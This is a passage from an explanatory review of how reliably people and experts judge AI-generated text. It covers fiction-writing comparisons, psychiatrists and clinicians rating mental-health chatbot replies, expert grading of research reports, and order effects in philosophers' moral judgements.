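|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained | Quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General | Style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General | Quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The two groups reached opposite conclusions about the quality of the prompted texts. The trained readers strongly favoured the style of the human texts, while the general readers were evenly split on style.

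The size of the gap depended on the model. For quality, trained readers chose the texts by GPT-4o and Gemini 19% of the time. They chose Claude's 43% of the time, which is not clearly different from an even split. General readers chose GPT-4o's texts 62% of the time, Claude's 60% and Gemini's 50%. A developer choosing between GPT-4o and Claude would therefore have had a clear answer from the trained readers but not from the general readers. These models are old now, so the figures are better evidence about the readers than about what AI can write.

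Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which over 86,000 general readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% again preferred the AI ones. Those readers chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical either.

### What low agreement shows

The trained readers agreed with each other much more than the general readers did. On the prompted texts, their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 for the general readers. A kappa of 0.08 means two general readers picked the same text about 55% of the time, a few points above chance.

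As a group, the general readers had a small but reliable preference for AI texts, although one reader's choice on a particular pair was little help in predicting the next reader's. A group preference can be reliable even when agreement is low. If every reader had a 57% chance of choosing the AI text in every pair, regardless of the texts, kappa would be zero, but the average over thousands of judgements would be very close to 57%. The general readers' actual average was nearly that precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 59%.

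Low agreement also doesn't show that the general readers were guessing. When they compared the fine-tuned texts on style, they chose the AI text 80% of the time, which random clicking could not produce. The researchers required written reasons and excluded people who used AI to write them or spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. The 30-second cutoff is a weak test, since two 300-word texts take more than two minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Some careless readers probably remained and pulled the figures towards 50%.

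The low kappa does show that one general reader is a poor guide to a particular pair. Either readers' tastes differ or each reader's choices are inconsistent, and having people judge the same pair twice could show which. Using more readers helps in both cases. A standard formula, $n\kappa/(1+(n-1)\kappa)$, estimates the reliability of an average of $n$ raters. For quality, it gives 0.62 for 19 general readers and 0.68 for three trained ones, so the larger group was nearly as consistent as the smaller one. Averaging more ratings within each group would not, however, make the two groups agree with each other.

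The trained readers had studied in similar programmes and may have learned the same preferences there, so their higher agreement doesn't prove that they were right.

### Fine-tuning changes the experts' minds

After the models were fine-tuned on an author's books, the trained readers preferred the AI texts too. They chose them 74% of the time for style and 58% of the time for quality (confidence interval 52% to 64%). General readers preferred them by a wider margin on both questions.

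A passage in the style of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte illustrates the change. A man named Kant comes out as gay in an email to everyone he knows, expects disaster and gets a few heart emojis. GPT-4o's prompted version compared his subject lines to tarot cards and the following weeks to overcooked spaghetti. All three trained readers preferred the human version; two objected to the tarot cards and two to the spaghetti. The fine-tuned version was crude, funny and full of internet slang, and all three preferred it to the same human text, mostly because of its narrative voice.

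With both groups pooled, the results varied by author. For style, readers chose the AI text 98% of the time for Roxane Gay but only 18% of the time for Tulathimutte. For quality, they chose it least often for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee (both 49%) and most often for Cheryl Strayed (92%). General readers made seven-eighths of these judgements, so the figures mostly reflect their preferences.

The comparison somewhat favored the fine-tuned models. GPT-4o corrected the grammar, spelling and any "awkward construction" in their texts, while the human version of the Kant passage still contains the typo "fanatasizing". These corrections could have affected the quality verdicts, but they seem unlikely to explain the much larger preference for the AI's style. The results also rest on only 30 fine-tuned texts, and the human writers were paid to imitate someone else, which may not be what they do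 best.

Removing obvious signs of AI writing may have mattered as much as improving the prose. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Some of the trained readers could probably tell too, even though nobody had told them who wrote what. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that these readers noticed clichés and overwrought prose in the prompted texts and marked them down for both style and quality. The correlation between trained readers' style and quality judgments fell from 0.64 for prompted texts to 0.39 for fine-tuned ones, which supports this explanation. But clichés alone explained only about 16% of the link between the detector's score and the trained readers' dislike of prompted texts.

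### The reasons readers gave

Chakrabarty and Dhillon, two of the same researchers, published a follow-up in January 2026 titled *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* They analysed the written reasons of the 28 writers and 131 general readers, then interviewed 21 of the writers. The follow-up used the same writers and design, so it does not independently confirm the original result.

The follow-up's percentages also look different because they are based on majority votes. Three trained readers voted on each pair, and the human text won 82.7% of the prompted comparisons for quality, although trained readers chose it in only 73% of individual judgements. Majority voting exaggerates a preference because a 2–1 vote counts as much as a 3–0 vote. The main study's much larger sample of general readers shows that the two groups differed on the fine-tuned texts, although the follow-up found no significant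 difference.

General readers tended to say the better text flowed well, was more organised or was easier to follow. If a text moved them, they said so without explaining how. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, 126 words on average compared with 79, and more often quoted particular lines. They discussed the narrator's perspective, imagery and sentence rhythm, and criticised repetition and over-explanation.

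The two groups could judge the same quality in opposite ways. One trained reader praised the fine-tuned Kant passage for its "idiosyncratic narrative voice", while a general reader who saw the same pair preferred the human version because the AI one was "hard to grasp at first". Another general reader, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". That complaint is reasonable as a judgement of quality but would be a mistake as a judgement of style, because Wallace is known for very long sentences.

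Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe the general readers as focusing on surface qualities and recommend experts for judging writing. But the quality question given to both groups listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as criteria, and defined coherence as how well ideas flow together. A general reader who praised a text because it "flows well" was answering the question as written. The trained readers added criteria that were not in the instructions. A question about originality or voice might have produced different answers from the general readers, and perhaps a smaller gap between the groups.

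### Telling the writers what they had chosen

Some weeks after the judging, the researchers sent each of the 21 writers 15 pairs of texts. In ten, another judge had preferred an AI text to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred an AI text to a colleague's. The researchers then held hour-long interviews with the writers.

Many of the writers interviewed were distressed. One was "pretty horrified", and another was "a little humbled, but mostly upset". Several had believed they could recognise AI writing and now doubted it. One questioned their own grasp of language, and another searched their own work for something a machine could not mimic. Some decided that the value of writing lay less in the finished text than in the thinking behind it. The interviews were bound to be unsettling, though, because the writers saw only cases in which the AI had won. On the prompted texts,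 they and their colleagues had usually chosen the human's writing.

Two of the comments give some reason to doubt the trained readers' verdicts. One writer admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen the easier text over the more original one. So trained readers may use the same shortcuts as general readers, at least when they compare short excerpts without context. Another writer said "you want to always be picking the person". A reader who feels that way and recognises a prompted text as AI has a reason to vote against it regardless of its quality.

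### Better judges or different tastes?

One explanation of the split is that the trained readers noticed faults that the others missed, as professional translators did with machine translation. Their agreement supports this, especially when they independently objected to the same metaphor. Some of their objections also support it because they are hard to answer. For example, one reader of the prompted Kant passage asked why reactions would "unspool" in technicolor and what that had to do with tarot. If this explanation is right, general readers should often change their minds when someone points out the faults. Researchers could test that by showing them the trained readers' reasons without revealing which text the trained readers chose.

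Alternatively, the trained readers may have applied a professional taste that most readers do not share. MFA students read many of the same books and learn to value restraint, concrete detail and a distinctive voice. One writer in the interviews compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" to the "homogenizing impulse" of MFA programmes. On this view, a general reader who likes a clear, emotional passage has not missed anything, and the trained readers agree mainly because they were taught similar things.

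Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) offer evidence for the second explanation in *The Reader is the Metric*. They combined five datasets in which 101 readers had rated 1,471 human and AI stories. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, using 17 features such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. They then grouped the readers by which features best predicted their choices, without using information about expertise. One group was mainly non-experts and gave more weight to readability and rich language. The other was mainly critics and professional writers, and gave more weight to the development of themes, varied rhetoric and shifts in emotion. Literature students fell into both groups.

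This suggests that readers have consistent preferences and that some of their disagreement is not random. But the experts and non-experts had mostly read different stories. Business students compared film synopses by average writers with synopses by a small AI model, and preferred the AI 58% of the time. Critics compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*, and preferred the AI 2% of the time. The features that predict a reader's choices depend partly on how the stories being compared differ, so the division between the two groups may partly reflect what they read. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by giving experts and non-experts the same pairs.

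The fine-tuning results suggest that the two groups' tastes overlap a good deal. Trained readers chose GPT-4o's prompted texts for quality 19% of the time and its fine-tuned texts 58% of the time. General readers' figure also rose, from 62% to 70%, which would be unexpected if they simply disliked literary prose. The comparison is not exact, because the fine-tuned texts covered fewer authors and had the grammar correction. Trained readers were still much less willing to forgive the faults of the prompted texts.

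Both explanations are probably partly right, and which matters more depends on the question. Whether a passage resembles Wallace is close to a factual question, and someone who knows his work well can answer it better. That is a good reason to trust the trained readers on style, where the general readers saw no difference between the human and prompted texts. Whether a passage is good depends more on its audience. A literary magazine editor has reason to care about the trained readers' judgment, while a company that sells light fiction has more reason to care about its customers'.

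The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study may be the wrong audience. The researchers treat them as broadly representative of people who buy books, but recruited them for their degrees, nationality and record on the platform, not for their reading habits. Someone who never reads literary fiction is not an ideal judge of an Ishiguro imitation meant for Ishiguro's readers. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), which had literary experts and enthusiasts judge very short stories in Spanish, found that verdicts varied with reading habits as well as expertise.

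The paper recommends using both kinds of reader, which works best if researchers report each group's judgments separately. On the quality of the prompted texts, weighting the groups equally would give a 42% preference for AI, which suggests a mild preference for human prose that neither group had.

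## Experts who disagree: clinicians and scientists rating AI answers

The creative-writing students agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, but specialists in other fields can disagree widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate the same chatbot replies, and the three barely agreed. Developers therefore can't always treat specialists' ratings as the right answer.

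### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The researchers wrote messages that someone with a mental health problem might send to a chatbot. The messages covered suicidal thoughts, self-harm, delusions, drinking, eating disorders and other problems, and varied in severity and in how openly the person described the problem. In one message about drinking, for example, the person complains of hangovers, while in another they only hint that their after-work routine has changed. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 replies.

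The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales together and discussing practice examples. Each then rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them. A 5 is the best score on every factor, so on the two factors about harm it means the reply poses no harm.

| Factor | ICC (one rater) | Alpha | Psychiatrist A's mean | Psychiatrist B's mean | Psychiatrist C's mean |
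|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
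| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where anything below 0.40 is poor by a common convention. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56, still below the same convention's 0.60 threshold for good. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for any number of raters, was negative for four factors but clearly below zero only for boundaries.

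### Why agreement on boundaries was negative

The boundaries factor covers how clearly a reply states the chatbot's limits and advises professional help when the user needs it. Psychiatrist A's average score on this factor was 1.69 points higher than Psychiatrist C's, the largest gap in the study. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that when one rater scored a reply high, the others tended to score it low. That does not follow. Alpha compares two kinds of disagreement:

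$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how much the scores for the same reply differ, and $D_e$ is how much any two scores drawn at random from the whole set differ. Suppose one rater gives ten replies a 4 and another gives all ten a 2. Their scores for the same reply always differ, but two scores drawn from the full twenty differ only about 53% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1/0.53, or about −0.9, even though neither rater ranked any reply above another. A constant difference in strictness can by itself make alpha negative. The ICC for boundaries was slightly above zero, so on the whole the psychiatrists did not rank the replies in opposite orders.

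The interviews explain the difference in strictness. C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

The psychiatrists could not settle their disagreement by consulting the rubric. It defines a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 as a reply that clearly states its role and recommends professional care when warranted. A reply that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. Jafari and colleagues call the dispute an irreducible conflict of norms, but a better rubric could remove part of it. If the rubric had separate items for whether the reply disclosed that it came from an AI and whether it recommended professional help, the psychiatrists would probably agree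 on both, though they would still disagree about how much a missing disclosure matters.

### More disagreement about suicide and self-harm

To compare topics, Jafari and colleagues measured how far the three scores for a reply lay from their average. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 give a deviation of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The average deviation was 0.60 for replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD, the lowest of any topic. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

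The researchers describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics, although hallucinations ranked slightly above suicide in their own figures (0.602 against 0.598). The ten replies that divided the psychiatrists most support this description better, since seven concerned suicide or self-harm, which made up a fifth of all replies. Jafari and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists tolerated different amounts of risk and disagreed about how directive a chatbot should be with someone in danger.

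### Three outlooks, one for each rater

After the rating, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and concluded that each had a coherent clinical outlook:

- Psychiatrist A put safety first and began by asking whether a reply could hurt someone. A reply that avoided harm usually passed, even if it did little to help.
- Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. A safe reply could fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat.
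- Psychiatrist C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. A chatbot cannot know these, so C wanted it to be explicit about its limits.

A short reply that gives a crisis line and little else might therefore satisfy A, seem too cold to B and lack the reminder that C wanted.

These outlooks may have caused the disagreement, but the study cannot show that they did. Each of the three raters had a different outlook, so the effect of an outlook cannot be separated from one person's habits. The psychiatrists also explained their scores afterwards, and may have made them sound more principled than they were. Each rated every reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have scored the same reply differently a second time.

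The harm scores also fit the account less well than Jafari and colleagues say. C gave the highest harm scores, which they interpret as C seeing the replies as the most harmful. But the printed rubric defines 5 as no foreseeable harm. If the three raters followed it, C considered the replies the least harmful and B the most harmful.

Finally, the psychiatrists read one reply to one message, without any history or the user's next message. B pointed out that a rater has to imagine the recipient, and that "I might imagine a different person than you do." The rubric was also new. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and present the study as proof that such disagreement can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. They doubt that more calibration would help, because long discussions might only teach the raters to conform.

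### Clinicians who did agree about suicide risk

Another project suggests that the procedure matters a great deal. VERA-MH, developed at the mental health company Spring Health, tests how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that in an early trial, clinicians gave the same rating as a colleague only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on what they were rating.

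The developers then revised the test. In the later study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six licensed clinicians rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, with three clinicians per conversation. The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, and their answers determined the ratings on five broader dimensions. For example, good practice in confirming risk meant asking at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when needed. Alpha was 0.77. The published counts of unanimous and split verdicts imply that pairs of clinicians gave the same rating about 83% of the time.

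The cause of the improvement is unclear. The clinicians had a detailed form, training, feedback after every 30 conversations, and conversations of up to 20 turns to read. All six worked for Spring Health, so they may have shared more assumptions than the three psychiatrists Jafari and colleagues picked for their different orientations. The form also inflates agreement somewhat, because when a clinician sees no sign of risk, the form automatically marks the other four dimensions "not relevant".

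The rubric already contained answers to some of the questions that divided the psychiatrists. For example, it classes a failure to remind users that they are talking to an AI as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm. Psychiatrists A and C could both apply that rule and give the same rating while still disagreeing about whether the rule is right.

### Empathy: what raters can see and what they have to infer

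Communication experts agreed fairly well about empathy, which sounds at least as subjective as boundaries. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared three experts with crowd workers on 200 text conversations where one person tried to support another. The supportive messages came from people, not chatbots. Each expert answered three to nine questions per conversation, depending on the dataset, and made 1,050 annotations in total. The median kappa between experts, weighted to penalise large differences more than small ones, was 0.58.

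Experts agreed most on features they could point to in the text. Kappa was 0.77 for whether the message gave practical advice and 0.76 for whether it explored the other person's experiences, but only 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences.

The crowd workers' average ratings had a median kappa of only 0.33 with the experts' ratings, and were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. One supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treated a personal problem as something everyone has. One of four crowd workers agreed, but the others took it as validation, encouragement to say more, or a sign of understanding. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers gave credit for good intentions.

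However, the experts were not clearly the better judges. Six of the questions asked how much a message would make the recipient feel understood, validated or cared for, and the recipients had answered these questions themselves. The crowd's ratings agreed with the recipients' more than the experts' ratings did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowd workers may both have rated generously out of politeness, in which case their agreement would not show that the crowd understood how recipients felt. Still, recipients are the best available authority on whether they felt understood, and the experts predicted this poorly even though they agreed with each other. The three experts also co-wrote the study, and one had trained with another.

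*What Users Cannot See* reports a similar contrast in chatbot replies. Agreement between two trained raters was 0.80 on soothing, 0.69 on reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and 0.40 on endorsing the user's view. Suppose a user writes that their sister skipped a birthday dinner because she is selfish. "That sounds painful" soothes, "could she have been overwhelmed?" reframes, and "she clearly doesn't care about you" endorses. "It makes sense that you feel let down by her" is harder to classify, because it could accept the feeling or the accusation. The confidence intervals for soothing and endorsing overlap, so the true gap in agreement may be smaller.

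Lay raters had more trouble identifying endorsement. A majority vote of about three lay raters per reply caught 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked. Lay raters also found replies from a chatbot playing a friend about as helpful as those from one playing a therapist, although the friend's replies contained more endorsement and less reframing.

### The criterion, the rubric, the raters or the replies

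The evidence is clearest for the criterion's effect on agreement, because the same experts, rating the same messages, agreed more on some questions than on others. Raters agree more when they can point to the words that justify a score, and less when they have to infer an intention or decide what a chatbot ought to do.

A rubric can replace some difficult questions with easier ones, as the VERA-MH form seems to have done. The choice of raters may also matter, but this is harder to judge. The groups that agreed best had an employer, a training programme or a teacher in common, while the psychiatrists were chosen to differ. Giving the VERA-MH form to a deliberately mixed group would show how much of the agreement comes from the form, but no study did this.

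Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers met specific medical criteria. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The criterion being judged accounted for 15.8% of the variation in verdicts, and the physician's general strictness for only 2.4%. Physicians could still differ in outlook. One who is strict about emergencies and lenient about everything else would have an ordinary average, and the resulting disagreements would be part of the unexplained 81.8%.

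The ICC also falls when the replies are all about equally good. Suppose rater differences and noise contribute a variance of 0.5. If the quality of the replies has a variance of 1.5, the ICC is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75. If that variance is only 0.1, the ICC is 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, even though the raters are just as careful. Most of the psychiatrists' average scores were between 3.5 and 4.8, so they may have had few bad replies to agree about. Kumar and colleagues deliberately included high- and low-scoring conversations from three of their four datasets, which makes agreement easier to reach. So differences in the replies, rather than in the experts, probably explain some of the gap between 0.58 and the psychiatrists' figures.

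### Scientists judging questions they chose or wrote

An expert in a field may know little about a particular question in it. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested whether that matters, using ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for AI systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. A language model grades each report on four criteria: whether it covers the expected content, whether its paragraphs are relevant, whether sources support its claims, and whether each citation supports the claim beside it. Hwang and colleagues compared the grader with five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree. They matched the experts to questions in three ways:

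- Random questions: two experts independently ranked the same three reports by overall preference, for 200 sets of reports.
- Chosen questions: four of the experts each picked five computer science questions close to their own expertise.
- Written questions: all five experts each wrote five questions on a topic they knew intimately, ideally from their own research.

For the chosen and written questions, the experts also rated every report on each of the four criteria. This took about 90 minutes per set of three.

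On the random questions, two experts reached the same verdict on a pair of reports 55% of the time, by a strict count that treated a tie from one expert and a preference from the other as a disagreement. Agreement was 73% when they compared a strong system with a weak one and 55% when they compared the two strongest systems, which supports the point that raters agree more when the outputs differ more.

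The table shows how often the grader and the expert picked the same winner, or both called a tie. The first figure in each cell is for chosen questions and the second is for written ones.

| Grader's score | Matches expert's overall preference | Matches expert's rating on the same criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 65% / 57% | 67% / 59% |
| Coverage | 25% / 25% | 58% / 60% |
| Relevance | 32% / 23% | 43% / 55% |
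| Claims with support | 43% / 49% | 63% / 53% |
| Citations that support their claim | 53% / 49% | 50% / 51% |

The language-model grader matched the experts' overall preferences in 39 of 60 comparisons (65%), but in only 43 of 75 (57%) when the experts had written the questions themselves. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a language model judges like a researcher from a neighbouring area, and not yet like someone who knows the topic deeply. The evidence for this is thin, because the drop could easily be chance, and the questions and one of the systems also differed between the two sets. Only one expert judged each expert-written question, so the study cannot show whether deeper knowledge makes experts agree with each other.

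A follow-up gives firmer evidence that depth of knowledge matters. The researchers went back to 151 passages where an expert and the grader had disagreed about relevance, and showed the expert the grader's reasoning where it was available. Experts stood by their own verdict about 15% to 17% of the time for both kinds of question. On the chosen questions, they more often switched to the grader's answer. On the questions they had written, they more often called the difference a matter of opinion. An expert who knows a topic less well may have more to learn from the grader's explanation.

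The table also shows that an expert's overall preference is a poor measure of any single criterion. The grader's coverage score matched the experts' preferences only 25% of the time but matched their ratings of coverage about 60% of the time, so the grader was much better at measuring coverage than the preferences suggested. Experts weigh several qualities at once when they choose a report, and these five weighed them differently. One expert's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to whether sources supported the claims. Asking experts about a criterion directly did not always improve the match, which stayed at about 50% for whether citations supported their claims.

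Mixed motives matter less for ranking whole systems, because differences between experts and questions partly cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. The correlation between the grader and the experts was 0.40 for the ranking of six systems and 0.25 for individual comparisons. Much of the remaining disagreement concerned Elicit, which the grader ranked second and the experts fifth. Without Elicit, the correlation between the rankings rose to 0.70. A developer can therefore use overall preferences to choose between systems, but needs separate ratings to assess the quality of a system's citations.

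### Criteria that experts leave unsaid or change

Experts' stated criteria do not always reveal how they judge. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used scores from nine experts who had rated automatically generated business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. The experts later wrote down how they had scored the proposals. The researchers then adjusted a language model to imitate each expert, with and without these criteria.

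Adding the experts' criteria made the model's imitation less accurate for seven of the nine experts, which suggests that the criteria did not fully capture how they judged. The experts may have relied on knowledge they could not put into words, or they may have described rules they had not really followed. But the model was small, and without the criteria it matched the experts' exact scores only 20% to 39% of the time, so it may have made poor use of the descriptions.

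Lin and colleagues also asked experts to score some proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues do not report how many scores they compared, and the percentages are consistent with as few as eight. Kocmi and colleagues found that professional translators were also inconsistent when they repeated their error marking after two months.

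Criteria can also change within a single session. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs to write criteria for AI answers after reading only the prompt, then revise them after reading three answers. The experts' first criteria drew on professional knowledge. One dietitian wanted any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar, while a lay user wanted the answer to list every ingredient.

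After reading the answers, experts added criteria in response to errors, and lay users added them in response to gaps. Both groups' criteria also became more alike, because people wrote about what they had just seen. Reading examples can remind experts of standards they had forgotten to mention, but it can also distract them from anything that all the examples leave out. Szymanski and colleagues see value in asking experts for criteria before they read any answers, when they rely most on their own knowledge.

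### Error, information or values?

Two experts may rate the same answer differently for at least three reasons. One of them may have made an error, such as overlooking a sentence about dosage. They may assume different facts, such as whether the user is a teenager or an adult. Or they may agree on the facts but have different values, as when one psychiatrist objects much more than another to an answer that doesn't remind the user they are talking to an AI.

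The scores alone cannot show which of these is responsible, but researchers could find out by changing one thing at a time:

1. Ask each expert what a reply would need in order to earn a 4. If their answers differ, clarify or split the criterion before going further.
2. Have the experts rate some replies again after a few weeks, without seeing their earlier scores. This shows how much their verdicts vary for no particular reason.
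3. Give everyone the same missing facts, such as the user's age and history, and have them rate again in private. If the verdicts converge, the experts had been working with different information.
4. Show each expert the passages and reasons that the other relied on, but not the other's score. An expert who says "I missed that" has found an error.

If the experts still disagree after these steps, and can explain each other's position, the difference is probably one of values. Steps 3 and 4 need a comparison group that rates again without new material, because Lin and colleagues' experts changed most of their scores even without it. The private ratings reduce the conformity that Jafari and colleagues worry about. The test cannot detect an error that both experts share, and a confident expert may talk a colleague out of a correct verdict. Planting known errors, as Kocmi and colleagues did with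 translations, would help with both problems.

Existing studies offer partial versions of this test. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were about 2.5 times as high when the user's question was ambiguous or lacked context. That would raise a 20% chance of disagreement to about 39%. Physicians did not disagree more on questions that medicine has not settled than on clear ones. This suggests that adding context would reduce disagreement, but only somewhat, because missing information explained about 3% of the variation.

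The dispute about boundaries looks mostly like a difference of values, made worse by an unclear rubric. C read the replies correctly, and knowing more about the user would not have told A whether a chatbot must always identify itself. The lay raters who missed endorsements may have made errors, which step 4 could confirm, or they may have defined taking someone's side differently.

Each cause calls for a different remedy. Training and more time reduce errors, and averaging across enough raters helps with random ones. Describing the user more fully reduces differences in information. Averaging does not resolve differences in values. If A gives a reply a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in a reply that is slightly too directive, a judgment neither psychiatrist made.

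Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before rating and keeping the ratings from each outlook separate. A developer releasing a single chatbot must still choose between outlooks. The developer can write that choice into the rubric, as in VERA-MH, where clinicians who dislike a rule can still apply it consistently and outsiders can see the rule.

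## Philosophers whose moral verdicts change with the order of cases

Experts can disagree even when each has a settled view, but order effects raise the possibility that an expert has no settled view. Researchers can detect order effects without knowing the right answer by giving the same cases to randomly chosen groups in different orders and comparing their verdicts.

Moral philosophers are a good test of whether expertise prevents order effects because they judge short invented cases as part of their work and know the famous ones well. Like AI raters, participants in the experiments read a short text, gave it a number and went on to the next, though the experiments did not involve AI.

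### Switch, Push and Drop

The most famous cases are based on a puzzle that Philippa Foot published in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. In it, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone acts.

- **Switch.** Flipping a switch diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person.
- **Push.** Pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path stops it and kills the hiker.
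- **Drop.** Pulling a lever drops one person into the boxcar's path, which stops it and kills that person.

One person dies and five live in every version, but most people think worse of Push than of Switch. The Doctrine of the Double Effect offers a justification for this difference, holding that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In Push, the plan works only if the hiker's body stops the boxcar, while in Switch it would work just as well if the sidetrack were empty. Drop also involves killing someone as a means, but without physical contact, so it helps to separate the doctrine from a dislike of pushing people.

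Philosophers disagree about whether the doctrine is right. Hardly anyone thinks that the answer depends on which case a person reads first.

### The first experiment

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared philosophers with two groups of non-philosophers. Participants judged trolley-type cases, pairs about moral luck (two people drive drunk and only one kills somebody), and pairs about doing and allowing harm (snatching a life preserver from a drowning person, or failing to offer your own). The order of the cases affected their judgments. For example, people more often judged the trolley cases Push and Switch morally equivalent if they had read Push first. Order effects were about the same size in all three groups.

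The participants then said whether they accepted some general principles. Among philosophers, 62% endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect after reading Switch first, but only 46% did after reading Push first. The order of the cases had no such effect on non-philosophers' endorsement. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected that the philosophers were rationalising, using their training to see which principle fitted verdicts that order had already influenced.

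### A larger experiment with time to reflect

The follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested whether the effect would be smaller among certain kinds of philosophers or when the questions were asked differently. The researchers emailed university departments in the US and recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. The philosophers included 104 professors who specialised in ethics.

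Each person rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The averages below combine philosophers and non-philosophers.

| Case | Average when rated first | Average when rated second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

All three ratings moved towards the case that came before, an effect called assimilation. The rating for Switch changed the most, from the good side of the scale to just past the neutral point of 4. The rating for Push changed much less.

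Because Switch moved further than the others, order also changed how many people gave both cases the same rating.

| Respondents and cases | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics specialists, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The ethics specialists shifted by 30 percentage points, three times as much as the other philosophers. This comparison included only 99 specialists, so their true shift could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 48 points, and the difference between them and the other philosophers could be due to chance. But the result does not support the idea that specialists resist order effects better.

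Of the philosophers, 77% said they already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine, 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them, and 20% claimed expertise on the subject. None of these groups showed a measurably smaller order effect than the other philosophers.

Half of the participants were in a reflection condition, which asked them to consider arguments on both sides and imagine different versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for participants who had no special instructions. They were also less likely to rate the two cases alike (39% compared with 54%). But the order of the cases influenced both groups about equally.

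The experiment shows that a well-designed fifteen-second pause doesn't remove the order effect. Philosophers may spend months on an argument, though, and the experiment didn't test whether a week with the cases would remove it.

### Were philosophers really no better?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman conclude that philosophers were no less subject to order effects than other academics. This is well supported for ratings of individual cases, because the experiment was large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference between the groups in the size of the order effect, and they found none.

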